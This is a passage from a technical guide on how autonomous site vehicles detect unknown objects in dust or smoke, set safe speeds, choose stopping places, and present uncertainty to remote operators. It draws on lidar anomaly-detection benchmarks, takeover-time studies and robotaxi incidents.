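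| Another viewpoint | Whether a second vehicle or a fixed site sensor detects something in the same place | Depends on the site |

The quickest check against random false echoes is whether the echo persists over several scans. If the radar gives a false echo in 1 per cent of scans, as in the earlier example, and the errors are independent, the chance of false echoes in three given consecutive scans is one in a million. The lidar return is better evidence of a solid surface because it comes from a different kind of sensor, but in the thicker case the lidar would not detect the object until it was only 11 m away.

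None of these observations is likely to identify the object in the 2 seconds before the vehicle enters the cloud. Several lidar points at 22 m would show that it is solid but might fit a pallet, a barrier or a crouching person equally well. The track would then stay in the unknown-object state. The planner therefore has to choose a speed without knowing the object's class.

### How a classifier can answer "none of these"

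The simplest way to let a classifier reject an object is to set a confidence threshold, so that it outputs "unknown" when no known class scores above the threshold. Softmax probabilities work poorly for this, as they do in the gas classifiers.

An energy score depends on the size of the raw scores as well as the differences between them. For scores *z*₁ to *z*ₖ it is

*E* = −ln(exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)),

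and a high value suggests an unfamiliar object. The two sets of gas scores that had the same softmax probabilities (4, 1 and 0, and −6, −9 and −10) have energies of −4.1 and 5.9, so a threshold at zero would accept the first set and reject the second.

This works only if the network gives unfamiliar objects low scores. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) show a lidar scan in which a network labelled a chair on a road "other vehicle" with high certainty. They explain that unusual objects often appear in familiar surroundings, which leads the model to assign them a known class.

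Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore train the network on artificial anomalies. Their software picks a patch of road in a normal scan and raises part of it into an irregular lump, using a smooth random pattern. The network has two outputs for each known class, one for the class and one for its unfamiliar counterpart. The score is

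*S* = *W* ln(Σ exp(*z*) over all outputs / Σ exp(*z*) over the known classes).

The logarithm is close to zero if the unfamiliar outputs are negligible, and 2.3 if their sum is nine times that of the known classes. The learned weight *W* corrects for rare classes. Roads and buildings supply most lidar points and bicycles very few, so a fixed threshold that suits the common classes may fail on the rare ones.

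Average precision depended heavily on the training examples. It was 2.1 when the network was trained only on the unlabelled leftovers of existing datasets, such as bins and parking meters, and 74.2 with the full method, which also used the artificial lumps and treated the leftovers as uncertain examples. Training only on leftovers probably teaches a network to recognise objects such as bins, which does little to help it detect an unfamiliar object such as a ladder that has fallen off a truck.

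Distance scores measure how far an object's features lie from those of normal scenes. In *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a network to reconstruct the features of ordinary road scenes. An unfamiliar object should produce a larger or different reconstruction error. They score the object by how far its error lies from the errors in normal scans, using essentially the formula that Chen and colleagues used to reject unlisted gases. This approach found some objects that a classifier had missed entirely, so the full method, RGDB, combines it with a classifier.

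### Results on lidar and camera benchmarks

STU is a benchmark for handling objects that a system cannot classify. Its data come from 70 drives past objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards, in a car with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. For safety, 68 of the drives were staged on quiet roads. Networks tested on STU are not trained on any of these objects, and scoring covers points within 50 m.

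The table gives results for the hidden test set. The first three methods are the dataset's own baselines. MaxLogit flags points whose highest raw score is low, the void classifier trains on unlabelled objects, and the deep ensemble compares three separately trained networks. An object counts as found if the flagged points overlap it by at least half. The last column is calculated from the published object scores.

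| Method | Average precision | Normal points wrongly flagged when 95% of unknown points are found | Unknown objects found | False objects per object found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 0.95 | 81.5% | 26.1% | 89 |
| Void classifier | 3.9 | 78.6% | 17.6% | 18 |
| Deep ensemble | 5.2 | 58.1% | 16.8% | 12 |
| Li and colleagues | 61.3 | 3.3% | 25.6% | 1.5 |

The newer method produces far fewer false objects than MaxLogit, but it finds no more real ones. By this measure, it still misses about three quarters of the unknown objects. It probably flagged points for some of these that matched the object's outline poorly, and a vehicle might brake for them anyway. Even so, the result is too weak for a vehicle to rely on this method alone.

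Scores on STU's public validation set are higher. Li and colleagues' method reached 74.2, and a later method called COVAL reached 89.0. Jiang and colleagues report 90.0 for RGDB, which wrongly flagged 0.08 per cent of normal points. These scores are not directly comparable with the hidden-test results, since Li and colleagues' method scored 13 points lower on the hidden set.

Camera methods score higher still. *LARAD* (2026) reports an average precision of 96.6 on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, an image benchmark, with 2.5 per cent of normal pixels wrongly flagged. Average precision depends on how rare the unknown objects are, so the higher score does not prove that cameras are better at the task. In a cloud, the camera also loses the detail that these methods need.

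The STU dataset covers only clear daytime conditions, so its results are of little use for judging performance in obscurants. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) released a successor with 12,661 lidar frames, some recorded at night or in rain or snow. They conclude that unseen objects remain a major challenge. About a quarter of the frames from drives with unknown objects come from rain or snow. The dataset has no category for dust, smoke or fog, so a builder of the site vehicle would have to record data in those conditions.

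### Why 5 per cent false positives is too many

Suppose a detector wrongly flags an unknown object in 5 per cent of the frames that contain none. At 10 frames per second, it would raise 1,800 false flags in an hour with no unknown objects. A vehicle that braked for each one would brake every two seconds on average.

Rates per point are even harder to interpret. According to *ReinSeg* (2026), the STU validation set has 193,879,969 points in 1,960 scans, and only 87,499 of them belong to unknown objects. An average scan therefore has about 99,000 points, of which about 45 belong to unknown objects. When set to find 95 per cent of the unknown-object points, the method of Li and colleagues wrongly flags 1.43 per cent of the normal points in this set, which is about 1,400 per scan, along with about 42 correct ones. At the rate reported for RGDB, the software would wrongly flag about 80 normal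 points per scan.

Combining scans over time removes many of these errors. If the software acts only after three flags in a row, and the errors are independent, the 1,800 false flags an hour fall to 36,000 × 0.05³, or 4.5. Waiting for the third flag delays the response by 0.2 seconds, in which the site vehicle travels 2 m. A real object flagged in 90 per cent of scans would trigger a response after the first three scans 73 per cent of the time, and usually soon afterwards in the remaining cases.

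Jiang and colleagues average scores instead of counting flags. Their software uses the vehicle's movement to align up to four earlier scans with the current one, then averages each point's score with the earlier scores from the same place. This steadies scores that fluctuate because the laser hits slightly different spots in each scan.

Accumulating frames does not correct an error that repeats. An oddly shaped bush can look unfamiliar in every frame, so more frames only strengthen the wrong result. If a tenth of the 1,800 flags came from such objects, about 180 flags an hour would remain. With each bush in view for 5 seconds, that is roughly four false objects an hour. A drifting dust front could cause the same problem, which is another reason to judge solidity separately.

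The method also depends on recognising the same object from one scan to the next. Software that starts a new track whenever an object's label changes, as Uber's effectively did, discards the evidence accumulated from earlier scans.

### A simple detector beside the learned one

The software can also look for obstacles without classifying them. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that avoiding collisions does not require knowing an obstacle's class. A route is collision-free if the vehicle never enters the combined area of all obstacles, and that area is the same whatever the obstacles are. Classes still help the software predict how obstacles will move and plan a smooth drive.

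Their design, Perception Simplex, runs a simple lidar detector beside a complete driving system. It works as follows:

1. The simple detector compares neighbouring lidar points in each vertical column. On flat ground the line between them is nearly level, and a change in slope of more than 10 degrees marks an obstacle.
2. The software checks whether the learned detector has reported something in the same place.
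3. If it has not, the software uses existence regions to calculate whether the obstacle could collide with the vehicle before the vehicle can stop.
4. If a collision is possible, the software overrides the driving system and brakes.

An engineer can calculate from the angles of the laser beams how tall an obstacle must be for step 1 to find it at each distance. No comparable calculation exists for a large neural network. The detection distance in turn sets a maximum speed,

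*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*,

where *D* is the distance available for stopping, *a* the braking deceleration and *L* the processing delay. In the team's simulation *a* was 7.5 m/s², *L* was 0.01 seconds and the obstacle was the back of a car, 0.75 m high. The limit came to 17.7 m/s, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 m.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public recordings. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and judged that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the labelled box was too large or misplaced, and in ten the detector had split one vehicle into two. The result is strong, although the people who judged those 163 cases had also designed the system.

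In simulations where the learned detector was made to miss a stationary car, Perception Simplex did as well below 17.7 m/s as a vehicle that braked from the first moment, but had more collisions above that speed.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would not have covered the woman in Tempe, even though the detector might well have found her. It also holds only if every laser beam returns from the first solid surface it meets. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails in dust, smoke and fog.

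One paper suggests dividing the lidar's range by the factor by which the extinction coefficient rises. This rule is far too pessimistic in thick clouds because it ignores how the echo weakens with distance, which already limits the lidar's range in clear air. Using the paper's figure for clear air, the rule would give the site vehicle's lidar a range of centimetres inside the cloud, whereas the range equation gives 17.5 m.

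False alarms are a more serious problem, and the published analysis does not model them. The front of a dust cloud can rise from the ground as steeply as a wall. The simple detector would then report an obstacle at 20 m that the learned detector had correctly left out, and the vehicle would brake. Bansal and colleagues leave the use of other sensors to future work. A natural addition for the site vehicle would be an equally simple radar rule, such as treating any echo that persists in its path for three scans as solid. That rule would catch the object at 35 m, but the vehicle would still brake for the dust at 20 m unless the software could safely overrule the lidar.

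## Choose what the machine does while it is unsure

The site vehicle has about a second to choose how to respond to an unidentified cloud 20 m ahead and an unidentified object at 35 m. Each of the six basic responses is wrong in some situations.

| Response | Suitable when | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The sensors cover the whole stopping distance and the cloud is known to be harmless | The path crosses space that no sensor has observed |
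| Slow down | More time would bring a useful reading | Fast traffic is close behind, or the vehicle should leave the area quickly |
| Look from elsewhere | Another position has a clearer view | Getting there means crossing unobserved ground |
| Stop | The vehicle can wait there safely | It is in a flammable cloud, a fast traffic lane or rising water |
| Retreat | The sensors have just observed the ground behind | Another vehicle is following closely |
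| Ask a person | The vehicle has already stopped or has many seconds to spare | A collision is seconds away, or many vehicles ask at once |

Moving to another viewpoint can help more than waiting. If a sensor at the side of the road had to look through only 5 m of the same cloud, 37 per cent of its laser light would make it through the cloud and back, compared with 5 per cent from the front.

### Safe speed from sensing range

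A vehicle can avoid a stationary obstacle by braking only if it detects the obstacle from beyond its stopping distance,

*d* = *vL* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *L* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², the site vehicle at 10 m/s needs 5 + 16.7 = 21.7 m. That is short enough for the echo at 35 m but too long to stay out of the cloud. If the vehicle starts to respond now, it crosses the edge of the cloud at 3.2 m/s and stops 1.7 m inside. Braking at 4 m/s² would stop it 2.5 m short of the edge.

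The result depends heavily on the ground. On wet clay that limited braking to 1.5 m/s², the vehicle would need 38.3 m to stop, so it would hit the object at 3.2 m/s even if it responded at once.

It is unsafe for the vehicle to hold its speed while it waits for the lidar to confirm the echo. To stop 2 m short of the object, it must respond when the object is 23.7 m away, but the lidar first detects a dark object in the cloud from about 22 m. If the vehicle slows to 6 m/s instead, it reaches that speed 19.3 m from the object, when the lidar can already detect it, and then needs only 9 m to stop. By then, however, it is 4.3 m from the cloud and can no longer stop before entering it. Slowing is therefore a good response to ordinary road dust, but the vehicle should come to a full stop immediately if the cloud is unidentified.

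Inside the cloud, the Perception Simplex formula from the previous section gives the speed limit, with the lidar's range minus a safety margin as the distance available for stopping. For the 17.5 m range calculated earlier and a margin of 2 m, the limit is about 8.3 m/s. The next table repeats the calculation for other ranges. The last column allows for a person walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s.

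| Basis for the lidar range | Range to a dark object | Limit, stationary object | Limit, approaching person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud weakens the laser half as much as visible light | 26.5 m | 10.7 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| Equally | 17.5 m | 8.3 m/s | 6.9 m/s |
| Twice as much | 11.0 m | 6.0 m/s | 4.6 m/s |
| Scaled from the fog-chamber test | about 6 m | 3.6 m/s | 2.3 m/s |

The last row assumes that the darkest board would disappear at the same optical depth in this cloud as it did in the French fog chamber. The scaling is crude, but only this row is based on a measured detection limit, so a builder without test data should start near 2 m/s.

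Setting the speed by radar's much longer range would be safe only if the radar reliably detected everything the vehicle must not hit, including a person standing beside a machine and a stack of dry pallets.

### How likely an object must be before the vehicle brakes

Suppose a collision costs *C*, an unnecessary stop costs *F*, and an object is present with probability *p*. If the vehicle does not brake, its expected cost is *pC*. If it brakes and thereby avoids any collision, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Braking is cheaper when

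*p* > *F*/(*F* + *C*).

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, the machine should brake when the probability of an object is above 1/1,001, or about 1 in 1,000. The radar echo in the earlier example of Bayes' rule raised that probability to 91 per cent, far above the threshold, so the machine should brake.

The rule also gives an awkward result when the radar detects nothing. In that example, the probability of an object is still 1.1 per cent, 11 times the threshold. Applied literally, the rule would make the vehicle brake for every cloud of this kind, whether or not there is an echo. The vehicle should usually slow down before resorting to a full stop, because a lower speed adds a few seconds to the journey and lets it stop for whatever appears.

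Braking can also cause harm. If a sudden stop carries a 1 per cent chance that a following vehicle causes an equally costly collision, the expected cost of the stop rises from 1 unit to 11, and the threshold rises to about 1.1 per cent. But if the object might be a person, a cost ratio of 1,000 is probably far too low, and a ratio of 100,000 would put the threshold at 1 in 100,000.

Thresholds this low work only if the detector's low probabilities are accurate in dust, not just on average. Few builders have enough recordings in dust to tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100. The speed limit is more dependable because it requires only a range.

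### What false stops cost

Mine operators rarely publish how often their driverless trucks stop unnecessarily, so a builder has to estimate the lost time. Suppose a loaded truck brakes from 10 m/s at 3 m/s², waits a minute for a remote operator to look at the picture, and accelerates again at 0.5 m/s². It loses about 72 seconds: 1.7 from braking, 60 from waiting and 10 from accelerating. At 4.5 false stops an hour, the rate that remains under the three-flag rule in the previous section, the truck loses 9 per cent of its working time. If the software could safely resume after 5 seconds of clear readings, the loss would fall to 2 per cent. On a single-lane haul road, each truck queuing behind also loses time.

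On public roads, stopping for a false obstacle also affects other people. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints that the cars had braked unexpectedly. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in April 2026. The taxis may not have stopped for false obstacles, but the effect on the traffic behind them would have been the same.

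Frequent false stops also pressure designers to make the software less sensitive or slower to brake, as Uber did with its one-second delay.

### When a stop is not a safe state

A minimal risk condition is the stable state that a system tries to reach when it cannot continue, often a stop in a safe place. Whether a stop reduces risk depends on where the machine stops, though designers sometimes treat any stop as a minimal risk condition.

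A vehicle stopped in a flammable cloud can ignite it for as long as it stays there, even with its power off. If the gas alarm sounds after the vehicle has entered, backing out along the route it has just observed is usually better than waiting, although moving could also ignite the gas. If the vehicle stops inside any unidentified cloud, someone also has to recover it in air that US workplace rules treat as immediately dangerous.

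The cloud in the example is drifting, which makes it harder to stop short of it. Braking at 4 m/s², the vehicle takes 3 seconds to stop. If the cloud moves towards it at 1 m/s, the vehicle stops 17.5 m from where it started, but the cloud's edge is then at 17 m, so the vehicle is half a metre inside. The vehicle should therefore plan to reverse as soon as it has stopped, provided nothing is behind it.

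On a fast road in fog, stopping in the traffic lane can be more dangerous than driving slowly. A driver following at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 109 m to stop. With visibility of 100 m, that driver would hit a stationary vehicle. If the vehicle ahead continued at 15 m/s, the same driver would need a gap of only about 39 m to slow to its speed. A vehicle whose sensors still support 15 m/s should therefore keep moving to the next exit or emergency bay.

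A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight. At 25 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, a small drone turns with a radius of about 110 m, so it has to detect a wall of smoke from farther away than that to turn before reaching it. Its equivalent of a minimal risk condition is to circle in clear air, which it can do only while its fuel or battery lasts. A helicopter or multirotor drone can hover, but close to dry ground its downwash raises more dust, so climbing away is often better.

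A builder can do much of this work in advance by marking on the site map where a vehicle may stop and which places it must leave before stopping. The planner then only has to choose among the marked stopping places that the vehicle can reach through observed space.

### Whether a person can help in time

If the remote operator needs 5 seconds to take over, the site vehicle will travel 50 m in that time, but the object is only 35 m away. For the operator to take over and stop the vehicle 2 m short of the object, it would have to be travelling at 5.6 m/s or less when the takeover request goes out.

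Five seconds is a reasonable figure for planning. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to resume control of an automated car. The studies had 4,556 participants and produced 520 average takeover times, measured from the request or the hazard to the driver's first intervention. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A takeover after 2.72 seconds would leave the site vehicle 7.8 m for braking, and it would hit the object at about 7.3 m/s.

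The table shows how conditions changed the average time within the same experiment.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, against hands free | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Looking at a hands-free task, against no other task | +0.29 s |
| Traffic present, against none | +0.49 s |
| More time available, against less | +1.35 s |
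| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes and traffic are based on five or fewer studies each. The effect of available time suggests that people respond faster when they have to, so part of the delay in a slow takeover is choice rather than inability. People improved on their second takeover, so operators of real systems, who may go weeks without one, may do worse for lack of recent practice.

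These averages understate the problem. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that individuals can take much longer than the mean and that collisions come from those outliers. The meta-analysis also measured how soon people intervened, not how well. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, with the participant already in the driver's seat. According to earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds is about adequate. At 10 m/s, a vehicle travels 70 m in 7 seconds and 100 m in 10 seconds.

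A remote operator has further disadvantages. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late and a command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the vehicle, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 5 m during the link delay alone. The operator may also have to find the right vehicle on the screen. Drivers who were holding a device took 3.61 seconds on average. If a remote operator holding a device took the same time, the total with the link delay would be 4.1 seconds, and the vehicle would travel 41 m.

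The vehicle has to make itself safe before it requests help from the operator. Once it has stopped, the operator can take a minute to compare the thermal image with the radar track or to phone someone nearby. Every request should have a deadline and a default action, so that a slow answer or a dropped link does not leave the vehicle waiting in a dangerous place.

### When many vehicles ask at once

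On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) reproduces Waymo's account of the power cut. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused "a concentrated spike in these requests", and the backlog delayed some responses, which added to the congestion. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), Waymo then told its fleet to pull over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves.

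Waymo's account confirms the surge, but the figure of 7,000 is for successful crossings, so it does not show how many cars asked for help or how long they waited. To see how quickly a queue can form, suppose each vehicle in a fleet of 300 asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 150 requests an hour, and five staff can handle 600. If a power cut makes every vehicle ask ten times an hour, 3,000 requests arrive an hour. After ten minutes 400 are waiting, and the next vehicle to ask will wait 40 minutes.

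Operators, like sensors, are subject to common-cause failures. A power cut, a storm or a dust cloud affects many vehicles together, so there may be too few operators if staffing is based on average demand, which assumes that vehicles need help at unrelated times. If a cloud stopped five trucks on a work site with one operator, the fifth would wait two minutes while the operator answered the other four.

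Waymo updated its fleet's software to let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests, but it also removes a human check the company had added as a precaution. Alternatively, one person could answer a question once for the whole fleet, for example by confirming that all the signals in a district are out. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car separately.

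Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Insurance Journal, 2025). This seems reasonable, because an earthquake could cut power, block roads and disrupt mobile networks at the same time. A site operator can run a smaller version of this test by having every vehicle send a help request in the same minute.

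### How robotaxi operators handled floods

The best-documented weather problems for robotaxis in 2026 involved floods rather than dust or smoke, but floodwater creates a similar difficulty because its surface hides what is below.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the current swept it into a creek. *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) reports that the company recalled about 3,800 vehicles and restricted access to areas where flash floods might occur. On 20 May, about a week after news of the recall, a Waymo in Atlanta drove through flooded roads several times with a journalist on board and then left her stranded. *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (AccuWeather, 2026) describes this case and another in which the water nearly reached a stalled car's headlights.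 Waymo then paused service in Atlanta and five other cities.

The problem returned on 18 November, when heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one car stopping in a flooded crosswalk and another idling in the road and telling its rider to stay inside. Waymo paused service at about 11 am, after cars had become stuck. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in an unofficial incident registry, adds that Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand.

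Five days later, Waymo acted sooner, suspending rides before storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Relying on a forecast also keeps cars off roads that stay dry, but it does not require a car to judge the depth of water from its surface. A work site can similarly clear the haul road before blasting, or when the wind is strong enough to lift dust from the stockpiles.

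These cases show that neither the recall nor the changes announced with it ended the problem. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the news reports cover the cars that got stuck and not the trips that ended normally.

### What UN rules require

Regulators usually address these decisions through the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), already in force, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It limits the car's speed according to both the surrounding conditions and the capability of its sensors, and requires the system to check its detection range continuously.

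Regulation 157 lists inclement weather among the events that can require the system to hand control back to the driver. If the driver does not respond, the system must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The regulation's definitions include both the hard shoulder and the car's own lane as possible stopping places, so a car could comply and still stop where others might hit it.

A broader regulation, number 185, would cover driverless systems but is not yet in force. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

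The rules reported by UN News (2026) require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human. The law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), explains that a parallel set of draft global rules requires manufacturers to describe the weather and lighting in which a system may operate. This parallel draft sets no numerical performance limits, so each manufacturer must justify its own visibility limit with evidence.

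Where a vehicle stops remains a weak point. *ADS* (2026), the engineering association SAE's comment on the draft from April, points out that the text does not define an unsafe place or require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reaches its fallback state in one. Regulators therefore might not learn about a car that stopped in a fast lane unless something else made the event reportable. China's standard, GB 44721:2026, includes a similar fallback and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that a car must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre if the person responsible fails to take over.

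None of these rules covers the site vehicle, but its builder can write an equivalent one. At 10 m/s the vehicle needs 21.7 m to stop, plus a 2 m margin. A cloud drifting towards it at 2 m/s would cover another 7.7 m in the 3.8 seconds the vehicle takes to stop. The vehicle should therefore start braking whenever an unidentified cloud comes within about 31 m on its route. In the example, it should have started braking 11 m earlier.

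## Warn the operator and show what is uncertain

As the site vehicle starts to brake, the remote operator sees a grey patch in the video. The software already has most of the information the operator needs, including an unclassified radar track and the limit of the lidar's range. The screen has to present this information within a few seconds without overstating how certain it is.

### What a time-critical message must carry

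A message of this kind needs five pieces of information:

1. What the system can no longer see.
2. What is in the path, and how sure the system is of it.
3. What the machine is doing.
4. What the person must decide.
5. When the decision is due, and what happens without one.

Here is a poor message for the site vehicle:

> WARNING! Perception degraded. Pallet (62%). TAKE OVER IMMEDIATELY.

A better one would be:

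The operator's display might read: "The machine is braking. It will stop in 3 s, then back away. An object is in the path 35 m ahead. It is probably solid (9 in 10), but its type is unknown and it could be a person. Beyond 26 m, detection relies on radar only. The cloud is unidentified, so the air should be treated as dangerous to life. Is anyone working near the cloud? Yes / No / Can't tell. The site alarm will sound in 30 s if there is no answer."

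The better message starts with what the vehicle is doing, a line the operator can read in two seconds at a typical speed of about four words a second. The whole message takes about 15 seconds to read, and the operator has that long only because the vehicle is already stopping. The poor message calls for a takeover that few people could complete in the 3.5 seconds before impact. It also doesn't show whether the vehicle is still braking, so the operator might assume that the vehicle has given up control.

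A warning is more useful when it identifies which sensors have a problem and where, which "Perception degraded" does not. "Beyond 26 m: radar only" alerts the operator that the road past that distance may not be empty even if it looks empty in the picture.

"Pallet (62%)" is the most dangerous part of the poor message. The figure could be the probability that the object is a pallet or that anything is there. If it is the probability of a pallet, the remaining 38 per cent covers everything else, including a person. The better message gives the probability that something solid is there separately from the object's type, and includes the possibility that matters most for safety.

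Showing a weak guess can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the AI's advice was wrong. Paying participants for accuracy made them more willing to suspend judgement and to override the advice, but they were still less willing to suspend judgement than people without AI. An operator who reads "pallet" may therefore stop considering other explanations. The "Can't tell" button makes doubt an acceptable answer, and the software should treat that answer as a "yes".

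The better message also includes a question about something that a person may know but the sensors cannot detect. The deadline for answering depends on the hazard. If the cloud drifts at 1 m/s, it reaches a work area 60 m downwind in a minute. If people there need 30 seconds to walk clear, the operator has 30 seconds to respond. An alert just before impact, as in several of the Tesla crashes, comes too late for a person to make a useful decision.

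### Confidence displays that change with conditions

A system can give its user one overall reliability figure or a confidence level that it keeps updating. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) compared the two in a study of 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped the pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other 15 could also see its current confidence. Each pilot flew 28 approaches.

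The pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. But both groups had some information about reliability, so the experiment does not show how either group compares with pilots who have none.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested a similar display on drivers in *Automation Transparency*. Thirty-four people rode for 20 minutes in a simulated self-driving car at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a motorway, in fog that reduced visibility to as little as 91 m. All of them did a visual search task on a tablet, and half also had a display of the car's uncertainty, a heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. Near the end, 7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle, the car prompted them to take over.

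The table shows the averages for that takeover. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

| Measure | Without display | With display | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s | significant, *d* = 0.77 |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² | significant, *d* = 0.96 |
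| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s | not significant |

The display therefore made the takeover safer, but not clearly faster. Drivers who had it also correctly answered more questions about the surrounding traffic when the simulation paused.

Despite these gains, drivers with the display reported more effort and solved fewer search tasks, even in good visibility. They spent 12 per cent of the time before the takeover looking at the display, and said they disliked having to check it constantly.

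The test conditions also favoured the display. Its heartbeat followed the visibility exactly, and the only takeover came when the fog was thickest. In everyday use, the uncertainty would often rise without any danger following, and drivers might learn to ignore the display.

Kunze and colleagues describe two earlier driving experiments with similar results. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers a schematic face with an uncertain expression in unclear situations, which increased the time to collision. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show how well the system was performing. Drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer than those who didn't, but took over faster. Kunze and colleagues found the opposite effect on attention, perhaps because drivers had to check their display more often.

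Peripheral cues, such as a light at the edge of vision or a vibrating seat, might avoid this problem. *Enhancing driving safety* (Kunze et al., 2017) proposed investigating unobtrusive cues because drivers have to keep glancing at an instrument panel and may miss a change. Helicopter pilots have a similar difficulty when the rotor blows up dust and hides the ground during landing. Engineers have built vests for them that vibrate on the side towards which the helicopter is drifting. A vibration can quickly indicate direction without a glance, but it carries little detail. When the vest is not vibrating, the pilot also cannot tell from it whether the helicopter is steady or the vest has lost its data.

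### Several possible answers instead of one

Conformal prediction gives the operator a set of possible labels, which grows when the classifier is less certain. A common version works as follows:

1. The builder runs the classifier on *n* labelled examples that it did not train on. For each one, the software records *s* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label.
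2. The builder chooses how often the set should contain the correct label, for example 90 per cent. The threshold *q* is the score in position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up, when the scores run from lowest to highest.
3. For a new object, the set includes every label whose probability is at least 1 − *q*.

With 99 examples, *q* is the 90th lowest score. If *q* is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of 0.15 or more. Suppose the classifier gives the object at 35 m a probability of 0.45 for a machine, 0.30 for pallets, 0.20 for a person and 0.05 for a barrier. The operator would see "machine, pallets or person" instead of just "machine".

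*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial of such sets. People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the correct label equally often. This suggests that varying the set's size helps, since a larger set signals more uncertainty. The comparison does not show that a set works better than a single label with a confidence figure.

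*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory doesn't define the best way for a person to use such a set. From the three labels above, the operator can't tell which is most likely, or whether to act on the most likely or the most dangerous. For the site vehicle, the safest rule is to act as if the object were the most vulnerable thing in the set.

That rule fails if the set leaves out the person. The 90 per cent figure is an average over objects like those in the examples, so examples from clear air do not guarantee it in dust. If people make up 2 per cent of the objects, the sets could omit "person" every time a person is present and still meet the 90 per cent target. A builder should check the figure for people separately, in dust, and keep "unknown" as a possible answer for objects that match none of the labels.

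### Why alarms lose credibility

Suppose a vehicle meets a hazard in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. Its alarm detects 95 per cent of hazards and also sounds in 5 per cent of safe encounters. In 100,000 encounters there are 100 hazards, and 95 of them set off the alarm. The 99,900 safe encounters cause 4,995 false alarms. Hazards therefore cause only 1.9 per cent of the 5,090 alarms.

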